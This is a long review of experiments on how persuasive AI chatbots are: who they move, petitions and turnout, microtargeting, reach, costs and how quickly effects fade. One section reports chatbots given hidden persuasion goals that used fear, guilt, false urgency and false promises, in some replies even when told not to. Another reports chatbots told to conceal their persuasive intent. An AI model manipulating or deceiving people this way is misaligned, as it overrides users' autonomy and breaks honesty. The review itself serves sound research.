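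A trait can change AI's advantage over human persuaders without changing AI's own effect. Suppose AI moves sceptics and sympathisers by 14 points each, while human persuaders move sceptics by 5 and sympathisers by 10. AI's advantage is then 9 points among sceptics and 4 among sympathisers, entirely because the humans were less persuasive with sceptics. AI's lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined likewise shows that it usually persuades better than people do, but not that it moves everyone equally. Part of the gap between sceptics and sympathisers may also be a ceiling effect.

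The Massachusetts experiment measured the effect of AI conversations on people with strong views. Among 99 strong opponents of legalising psychedelics, a conversation raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group. Among 209 strong supporters, a conversation lowered it by 5.6 points. Both groups moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and both had room to move because they started near the opposite end of the scale. The opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the case for legalisation may have been stronger than the case against. With so few opponents, the difference could also be due to chance.

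In the presidential election experiment, the gap between the two chatbots was about 2.1 points among people who clearly favored Harris and 3.7 among people who clearly favored Trump. The difference between the two groups is only just distinguishable from chance. In Canada and Poland, the gap did not clearly depend on which candidate people had preferred.

Lin and colleagues also used causal forests, the machine-learning method that searches for subgroups, to find which traits best predicted a larger effect on candidate preference. In Canada the most important trait was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less. The analyses in both countries included age and trust in AI and used almost the same list of traits overall, so neither looks like a universal marker of persuadability.

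These searches were exploratory, and a trait's importance score reflects how often the trees used it to divide people, not how much it matters. Trust in AI could make people more responsive, or it could just be a sign of something else, such as being used to chatbots. If trust is a cause, it would make people more responsive to AI in particular rather than easier to persuade in general. Today's results would then be a poor guide to the future, because trust in AI can rise or fall as people gain experience with it.

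### Changing minds and prompting action

Opinion ratings can be a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to get participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

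Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led people to give an extra 4.9% of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The versions of the chatbot that most increased support for a petition did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations compare chatbots rather than people, so people who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. The correlations are also very imprecise. With only eight strategies, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

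Better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things comes from how much people said they learned from each version of the chatbot. This correlated strongly with opinion change (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but weakly and negatively with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people make a specific plan to act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

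Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the gain in signatures came mainly from those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions seemed stable only because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. Someone who has long wanted to protect trees has little to learn from a chatbot about why trees matter, but may never have been asked to sign a petition.

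Lin and colleagues found something similar in the American election. The chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, but raised the likelihood of voting mostly among supporters of the candidate they promoted. Trump supporters rated themselves 2.2 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one, and the equivalent difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Talking to the opposing candidate's chatbot did not make people less likely to vote, as Harris supporters' ratings rose by 0.4 points after a pro-Trump conversation and Trump supporters' by 0.2 after a pro-Harris one, though neither change was distinguishable from zero.

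People whose opinion ratings barely change may therefore be the easiest to move to action. A campaign seeking signatures, donations or turnout would find its best targets among people who seem hardly persuaded in most experiments.

AI can also beat professionals at prompting action. In the last experiment of the study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants first talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. These conversations raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while conversations with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. However, signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are easy, and neither experiment shows that a chatbot could get people to do something that demands much more of them.

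### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Most of these experiments allowed any kind of argument. Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of a Gemini 3 Pro chatbot that differed in how freely they could manipulate. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The subject was a public policy, a fictitious investment or a fictitious food supplement.

Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting people to choose the riskier investment. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive or invent information. Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second, so the chatbot sometimes used these tactics without being told to.

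The manipulative version was little more successful than the other. The researchers measured whether people strengthened their existing view, switched sides, agreed to an action such as signing a petition, or gave up some of their bonus. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on three of these four outcomes, with no clear difference between the versions. On investments, both again beat the cards on three outcomes, and the manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening people's existing views.

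The results for supplements were more mixed. The manipulative version got more people to switch sides than the cards or the version without manipulative instructions did. But the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The cards were persuasive too, so this is not backfire in the usual sense. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been especially convincing because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects.

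People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, a chatbot might appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. None of the tactics was clearly linked to what people did afterwards.

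Outcomes varied widely between countries. They differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with Britain or the United States, but in fewer than half of the comparisons between Britain and the United States. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to act or give up money but less likely to strengthen their existing views.

This is weaker evidence about persuadability than it first appears, because the comparisons pooled the experimental conditions and counted how often each outcome occurred in each country, instead of measuring how much the chatbot added to the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to donate whatever they had read, the countries would differ even if the chatbot had the same effect in both. The policies discussed also differed between countries. The results give good reason not to assume that British or American findings apply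 in India, but they don't show that Indians are easier or harder for AI to persuade.

### Who agrees to talk

Random assignment doesn't make an experiment's participants typical of the public. In all three projects, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited online survey workers. In the study with debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour, and many came back for several conversations. The researchers also removed people who failed a check of whether they were engaging with the task. All of this favours people who will read what a chatbot writes and reply to it.

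Adjusting a sample to match the public's age, sex and politics can't fully correct for people choosing whether to take part, because two people with the same profile may differ in their willingness to discuss politics with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose to take part might respond differently. They could be harder to persuade if they avoid such conversations because their minds are made up, or easier if they avoid politics because they know little about it.

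People also don't usually agree to be persuaded. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the election experiments, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This warning may have put them on guard and reduced the effects. In the petition experiments, researchers instead told the chatbot not to reveal its intentions.

A rare test outside paid surveys suggests that most people would ignore an invitation to talk to a chatbot. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted abusive comments to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot, without payment. Only 12% responded. If talking to a persuader moved that 12% by 14 points and left the rest unchanged, the average effect across everyone invited would be about 1.7 points.

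Even among the 893 people who agreed to take part, the researchers found no significant difference in abusive posting over the following month between those who talked with a chatbot and a control group who did not. About a fifth of the conversations contained some self-reflection, and some people expressed remorse, so someone reading only the transcripts would have thought the conversations were more successful.

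The experiment ran in 2023 and 2024 with older GPT models, and a habit of insulting strangers is probably harder to change than an opinion about a policy. But the experiment also suggests one way that results from volunteers can mislead. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a constructive conversation, so the chatbot may have had its most constructive conversations with people who were unlikely to post abuse again anyway.

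## What a persuader gains by targeting

A persuader can use differences between people by sending them different messages or by choosing who gets a message at all. The gain from each method depends on different facts about the audience, so a campaign might benefit a lot from one and hardly at all from the other. Most microtargeting experiments test the choice of message, and their results range from no gain to a large one.

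### Choosing the message

Suppose a campaign has two messages, and the public consists of two groups of equal size that respond to them differently.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A to everyone | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B to everyone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Either message moves the public by 4 points if everyone gets it. Matching messages to groups moves it by 5.5 points, a gain of 1.5. The general rule is:

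gain from choosing the message = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

A persuader gains nothing by targeting if the same message works best on both groups. If message A moves the first group by 6 points and the second by 4, and message B moves them by 3 and 2, the groups respond differently to each message, but the campaign should still send A to everyone.

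Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, build a statistical model around this point. In their model, the gain depends on how much people vary in their response to each message, how much the messages differ in average effect, and how closely a person's response to one message matches the same person's response to another. Researchers have paid less attention to this last factor, which can matter a great deal. Suppose two messages have the same average effect, and responses to each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the correlation between a person's two responses is ρ, then a persuader who knew everyone's responses would gain:

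gain = σ × √((1 − ρ) / π)

If responses to each of two messages have a standard deviation of 4 points, choosing the better message for each person gains 2.3 points when the two responses are unrelated, 0.7 when their correlation is 0.9, and zero when they match perfectly. A persuader therefore gains little from choosing between messages if some people are generally persuadable and others generally stubborn, because the same people respond to every message. Choosing helps when different messages persuade different people, but Coppock argues that groups move in parallel, in which case it would help very little.

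Shchetkina and Berman tested their model on two large field experiments that had tried 22 and 19 ways of encouraging people to get a flu vaccination. Choosing a message for each person improved on the best single message by 4% in one experiment and 18% in the other. The second gain was larger largely because that experiment had more relevant information about its participants. They also found that having more messages to choose from sometimes reduces the gain, for example because a longer list is more likely to include a message that works well on nearly everyone.

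### Choosing the audience

Now suppose a campaign has only one message, which moves 80% of people 5 points towards the campaign's aim and pushes the other 20% away by 10 points. Sending it to everyone has an average effect of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If the campaign skips the 20% it would push away, the average across everyone, including those skipped, doubles to 4 points.

gain from skipping people = share of people skipped × average backfire among them

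This gain depends on the message really backfiring with some people, which is more plausible for endorsements than for facts or arguments. For example, a campaign could have shown Donald Trump's 2020 vaccine endorsement only to strong Republicans, avoiding the Democrats it put off.

If a message backfires on nobody, skipping people cannot increase its total effect, but it can save money or effort. Suppose a message moves one person in five by 10 points and everyone else by 2, and the campaign can afford to reach a fifth of the public. Reaching people at random moves average public opinion by 0.72 points. Reaching only the responsive fifth moves it by 2 points, nearly three times as much. Knowing who is generally persuadable is therefore very useful for choosing whom to reach, though it is little help in choosing between messages.

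The best audience also depends on what the persuader wants. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effects were 15.9 and 26.5 points. Opponents have more room to move, which may explain part of the difference. A persuader seeking votes may still do better with people near the middle, because moving someone from 45 to 60 on a 100-point scale might win a vote, while moving someone from 10 to 25 probably wouldn't.

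A persuader who wants people to act may need a different audience, since the extra signatures in the petition experiments came mainly from existing supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a campaign could ask someone a single question about where they stand, then use the answer to decide whether to argue with them or just ask for a signature.

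### When the persuader guesses wrong

Real persuaders have to guess how each person will respond. The table below uses the examples above and assumes that the persuader assigns a given share of each group correctly. It adds a case in which message A is better overall, moving the groups by 6 and 4 points while B moves them by 3 and 5.

| Correct guesses | Choosing between evenly matched messages | Choosing when A is better overall | Choosing the audience |
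| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| No targeting | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

*Average effect across the whole public, in points.*

When the messages are evenly matched, targeting helps if more than half of guesses are correct. When A is better overall, targeting does harm unless more than 75% of guesses are correct, because wrongly sending B to someone in group 1 loses 3 points, while correctly sending it to someone in group 2 gains only 1. Choosing the audience helps only if more than two-thirds of guesses are correct.

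A persuader also has to estimate how well each message works in each group, and chance makes targeting look better than it is. Suppose two messages both move everyone by exactly 4 points, and a campaign tests them in 24 small groups where each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Choosing the message that scored higher in each group would seem to beat the best single message by about 1.3 points, although the true gain is zero. Testing the choices on new people would show that the gain isn't real. Targeting on more traits can make this worse, because the groups get smaller and the estimates less precise.

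### Matching advertisements to people

Much of the interest in psychological targeting comes from field experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017, which found that Facebook advertisements drew more clicks and purchases when they matched users' personalities. But advertising platforms make this kind of result hard to interpret. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms choose which users see an advertisement based on its content, so a test of two advertisements also compares two audiences that were not randomly assigned.

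In an invented example, keen shoppers click on any advertisement 4% of the time and everyone else does so 1% of the time. The platform's software shows one advertisement to an audience that is half keen shoppers, and another to an audience that is one-fifth keen shoppers. The first gets clicks from 2.5% of viewers and the second from 1.6%. The first therefore looks over 50% more effective, although both would do equally well with the same audience. Clicks on a platform are thus weak evidence that matching advertisements to personality works, though this doesn't show that matching fails.

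Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide who sees what. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most careful, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about two policies, a US immigration bill and universal basic income. They used the results and a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested these predictions on over 5,000 new people, comparing targeted advertisements with the best single advertisement and with one picked at random.

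Targeting by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit. The gain differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Even a 70% gain can be small in absolute terms, since it would raise an effect of 2 points to 3.4. The researchers also doubt that campaigns could easily do this in practice, because campaigns rarely learn whose opinion or vote they changed, while online sellers quickly learn who bought their goods.

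AI can now also write the matched advertisements. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four experiments in which people rated political messages as slightly more persuasive when the style suited their personality. In a simulation based on those results, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moved about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the rating scale. Replacing the worst match with the best moved about 11,400 more past it, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison. These figures reflect how people rated the messages, not changes in their opinions or votes.

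Warning people that a message is targeted may not remove its advantage. In three experiments with pop-up warnings, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that targeted messages were still more persuasive than untargeted ones (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### When AI writes the tailored message

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing one from a fixed list. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether this makes messages more persuasive, using 8,587 participants. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four policies. Some people got a message tailored to between one and nine of their own traits, such as age or party. Others got a message tailored to the wrong traits, or the best generic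 message GPT-4 could write. A control group got no persuasive message.

| Policy | Tailored to the right traits | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

*Effects in percentage points, from Hackenburg and Margetts.*

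On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did clearly worse. Each extra personal trait added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points, and no single trait was more useful than the others. But the NATO results show that GPT-4's tailoring made a difference, because messages tailored to the right traits were far more persuasive than those tailored to the wrong ones.

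Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may have misrepresented what particular groups believe. Or it may have captured the typical view of a group such as Democrats but not the variation within it, and so written messages that came across as stereotyped. They stress in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they don't regard personalisation as ineffective in general, and that later models or other methods may do better.

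Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on what schools should teach, using a generic message, a tailored message, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring made no clear difference, either overall or among people with particular starting opinions.

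Two features of the design may have limited what tailoring could add. Everyone received arguments against their own position, so even the generic messages were based on the most useful fact about each person. When Argyle and colleagues summarised the core argument of each message, the tailored and generic summaries were very similar. GPT-4 mainly changed how it presented the same case to each reader.

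A newer study, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), measured donations instead of opinions. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read short social media posts for six cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older religious conservative man might see a post meant for a young secular liberal woman. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

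In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, but they raised more than posts written for the opposite profile. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts written for the wrong profile. The gain over generic posts was about 23%, but only a quarter of a cent per post. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and people wrote the rest. The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain the different results. The human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize, which may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

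Readers also rated the AI's posts tailored to the wrong profile as clearly less persuasive than its generic posts, but they didn't rate its correctly tailored posts any higher than the generic ones. In ratings, then, tailoring carried a risk and brought no benefit. Caffier and colleagues say that mismatched tailoring backfires, but every group saw an appeal for money, so the mismatched posts may still have raised more than no appeal would have. The mismatched posts also targeted the opposite profile, a harsher test than ordinary mistakes, which usually get only one or two traits wrong.

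### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the comparisons that researchers choose. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, messages matched to people's traits did 1.7 points better than mismatched messages and 1.4 points worse than generic ones, though neither average difference was statistically clear. Researchers who tested only matched and mismatched messages might have concluded that tailoring works. A campaign's alternative to targeting is usually its best generic message, so a comparison with that message is more useful for judging what the campaign would gain.

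The method of matching messages to people probably matters too. Tappin and colleagues used data on how thousands of people had responded to particular advertisements. In most of the AI experiments, the model tailored its message to a list of the person's traits, without data on what had persuaded similar people. Testing many messages and learning from the results may therefore be more effective than tailoring them from traits alone, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

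Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points to experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy without consistently affecting donations. By contrast, in a 2024 study by Matz and others (cited in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026), personalised ChatGPT messages did better both on ratings and on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. The topic matters too. Earlier research cited in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that personalisation works on weak or moderate opinions but not on strongly held personal ones.

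Finally, tailoring can give a persuader a useful gain even when a study finds "no significant difference". Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. Their messages moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, so tailoring could have made them a third more persuasive without the researchers detecting it.

### Conversations that adapt without a profile

The most precise estimate for conversations comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three ways of using personal information. They gave some chatbots the listener's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They trained others on earlier conversations that included this information and nine more items, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. They also used all this information to train the model that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies.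 Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

This effect is small, but the comparison is with a chatbot that has no profile and can still learn about the listener by talking to them. Suppose someone opposes a new railway because of its cost. A chatbot with a good profile might guess this at the start. One without a profile finds out when the person mentions it, and can then answer the objection directly. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the related point that, in experiments, the same instructions to a chatbot can produce very different conversations with different people. So even a generic conversation is partly personalised, unlike a generic leaflet.

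If this explanation is right, the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to ordinary listening and replying. The total value of adapting to a person could be larger, but experiments haven't isolated it. In the same experiments, conversations were more persuasive than written messages, but they may have contained more facts. Argyle and colleagues found that a conversation was no more persuasive than a single message.

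*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that opinions shifted more when a chatbot asked personal questions or tailored its messages, though the link between calls to action and opinion change was more than four times as strong. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and people who are open to changing their minds may also be more willing to answer personal questions.

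Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 out-persuaded human opponents in about two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the person it was debating, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). GPT-4 may have had an advantage even without the information, so the figure doesn't show how much the information contributed. *LLM-Generated Ads* describes the evidence on the added value of detailed microtargeting as mixed.

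Age, sex and party also reveal much less about a person than months of chat history. Research on AI persuasion has barely begun to use richer data. When Hölbling and colleagues reviewed studies comparing AI and human persuaders, they found only one that explicitly personalised the AI's messages.

*Tailored to you* is one of the few experiments to test the effects of an assistant's memory over several days. It randomly assigned 992 people to talk about their relationships with one of three chatbots for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One had summaries of earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and the third had no information about them. By the fifth day, people had changed their views of how competent and useful the AI was and how close they felt to it, mainly because they had kept using it, whether or not it was personalised.

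*Tailored to you* found that personalisation affected what people disclosed to chatbots and how they felt about seeking advice. This matters for targeting because what people tell an assistant could later help a persuader choose which subjects to raise with them, and when. The experiment did not measure persuasion, since the chatbots weren't trying to win anyone over to a position. It also lasted only five days, which is too short to produce the kind of record that a long-term user builds up.

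### Targeted voter suppression in 2016

Targeting matters more when a persuader wants to keep people from voting. Suppose an election is evenly split, turnout is 66% on both sides, and an advertisement lowers turnout by 2 percentage points among those who see it. If everyone sees it, both sides lose the same number of votes and the result doesn't change. If only one side's supporters see it, the other side wins by about 1.5% of the votes cast.

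Several groups tried targeting voters in the 2016 US presidential election. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-linked propaganda operation, posed as an African American group on Facebook and urged Black Americans not to vote. It reached them by choosing interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." from Facebook's list, so it didn't need an elaborate psychological profile.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) measured who saw voter suppression advertisements and whether those people later voted. About 13,500 Americans agreed to install software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the election. The researchers identified 59,771 voter suppression advertisements by searching for terms typical of them. Some called for a boycott or gave false information about voting, while others promoted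 third-party candidates or attacked a candidate whom the viewer's own side supported. The sponsors had not reported their campaigns to the authorities, but not all of the sponsors were Russian.

Non-white people in battleground-state counties where minorities form a majority saw disproportionately many of these advertisements. To estimate the effect on voting, Kim and colleagues compared people who had seen at least one with people who had seen none. They gave extra weight to some people in the comparison group so that the two groups matched on 35 traits, including income, party and voting history. According to official records, turnout was 65.89% among those who had seen the advertisements and 67.75% among those who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 3.2).

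The differences were much larger in the groups that received the most advertisements.

| Group | Difference in turnout (pp) |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | −1.9 |
| Battleground states | −5.8 |
| Non-white people in battleground states | −7.5 |
| Non-white people in minority counties | −15.0 |
| Non-white people in minority counties of battleground states | −17.3 |

*Selected results from Kim and colleagues.*

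These figures are less reliable than experimental results because nobody assigned the advertisements at random. Advertisers and Facebook's software may have picked people who were already less likely to vote, even if users didn't choose which advertisements they saw, as Kim and colleagues argue. The same problem affects platform tests of personality matching. Adjusting for 35 traits reduces it but can't remove the influence of traits nobody recorded. However, a check using turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen these advertisements, gave little sign of a false effect.

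The result also depends on the comparison group. Turnout was lower among people who had seen the advertisements than among people who had seen only other political advertisements, but the difference was not statistically significant. Turnout also did not differ significantly between people who had seen the advertisements and people who had seen no political advertisements. Splitting the comparison group makes the estimates less precise, so these results don't rule out an effect. But other political advertisements were associated with higher turnout, so the difference from the combined group may partly reflect those advertisements encouraging people to vote.

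The largest subgroup figures deserve even more caution. Some of the subgroups were small, with very imprecise estimates, and extreme results are more likely in small groups. A large difference in a targeted group doesn't show that targeting made the advertisements more powerful, because an advertiser may have picked a group whose turnout would have fallen anyway. Kim and colleagues' claim that a difference of 1.86 points amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally would be true only if roughly every adult in the United States had seen the advertisements.

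A field experiment provides better evidence on digital advertising and turnout, and it points to smaller effects. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a large digital campaign in a presidential election and concluded that even campaigns like this probably have only modest effects on which side's supporters turn out. The campaign did not try to deceive people about how to vote or pose as members of their community, so the experiment cannot rule out larger effects from advertisements that do.

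## What limits influence across a population and over time

A message can work well in an experiment and still change little outside it, because most people never see it, its effect fades, and opponents answer it. Human persuaders have faced these limits for decades, and AI weakens some of them much more than others.

### Reaching people

A message can persuade people only if they first receive it and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to have the conversation. Outside an experiment, both steps count:

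average effect on the public = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose an advertisement moves viewers by 1 point and reaches 30% of the public. Its average effect across the public is 0.3 points, about twice that of a chatbot that moves users by 14 points but reaches only 1% of the public.

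In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots running on Claude models were about as persuasive as videos. The first experiment's video was a teacher's three-minute personal story, and the second's were real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

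The researchers then ran small trials to see what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, with and without offering a $1 payment, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
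| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

*Estimates from Chen and colleagues.*

With a lasting effect of 5 points, one conversation in 20 wins a supporter. At $3.68 per conversation, each supporter therefore costs about $74.

Chatbots look cheaper than the video advertisement here only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would lose 99% of its effect outside a survey and that the chatbots would lose none. They expected the video to do worse where nobody tells viewers to pay attention, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per supporter, far less than any of the chatbots.

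The estimate of the chatbot's effect should probably be lowered too, because survey participants engaged with it more than people who came from Meta advertisements did. The reduction may be smaller than for an advertisement, since people typing replies are at least paying attention.

Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale because few people engage with them. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. If that response rate held, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win about 5,500 supporters.

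Cheaper AI would barely lower the cost of an unpaid conversation. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 total, and the rest was spent on getting someone's attention.

### Results from real campaigns

In field experiments, real campaigns contact some randomly chosen voters and leave others alone, so the results reflect both whether messages reach people and whether people accept them. Kalla and Broockman summarise 49 of these experiments, on contacts such as mail and door-to-door visits, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* (2017). Their best estimate of the effect of these contacts on people's choice of candidate in an American general election is essentially zero.

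Campaigns change minds more easily in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Chatbots similarly had much larger effects on the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics than on the choice between Harris and Trump. Persuasion early in a general election can look successful, but voters have often forgotten it by election day.

Some campaigns have done better by using experiments to find persuadable voters. Working America, a group linked to the largest US labour federation, tested its approach on some voters, then concentrated on the kinds of people who had responded. In one state's presidential race, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing people based on polls, experience and intuition. AI could make this method cheaper, so a campaign could test more messages and then hold as many conversations as voters would agree to.

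Digital advertising can already reach large audiences, but its effect on votes also seems small. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) describes an experiment run with a Democratic-leaning group before the 2018 elections in Florida. The researchers showed videos attacking Republicans over gun laws to Facebook and Instagram users in randomly chosen postal areas, then compared official precinct results there with those elsewhere. The estimated change in the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85.

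The true effect could still be more than a point in either direction, enough to decide a close race. When Coppock and colleagues combined their result with three earlier field experiments, they estimated a gain of 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The Florida result could also reflect weak persuasion, poor reach, or both. The videos got more than 1.1 million views of at least three seconds, but people watched to the end only about 118,000 times, so many voters in the chosen areas probably saw little or nothing.

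None of these experiments tested a chatbot. A chatbot might be more persuasive to the voters who reply to it, but most of those voters would still know which party they support.

### How quickly effects fade

Several experiments have measured retention after AI conversations.

| Persuader | Time since the message | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 2025 experiments | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
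| Claude chatbot | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video | 5 weeks | 56% |
| AI, study with debaters | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, study with debaters | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

*From Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), Chen and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). The two figures for GPT-4o come from two sets of conversations.*

How much of a persuasive effect lasts depends partly on how it is measured. The 57% retention for Chen and colleagues' chatbot is based on average answers on a five-point scale. Measured by the share of people who supported the college fees policy, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so roughly 38% of it remained.

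Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would remain after five months. The study with debaters found that 14% remained after five to ten months, and even the low end of its confidence interval corresponds to about 3%. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but a small part of the change seems to last.

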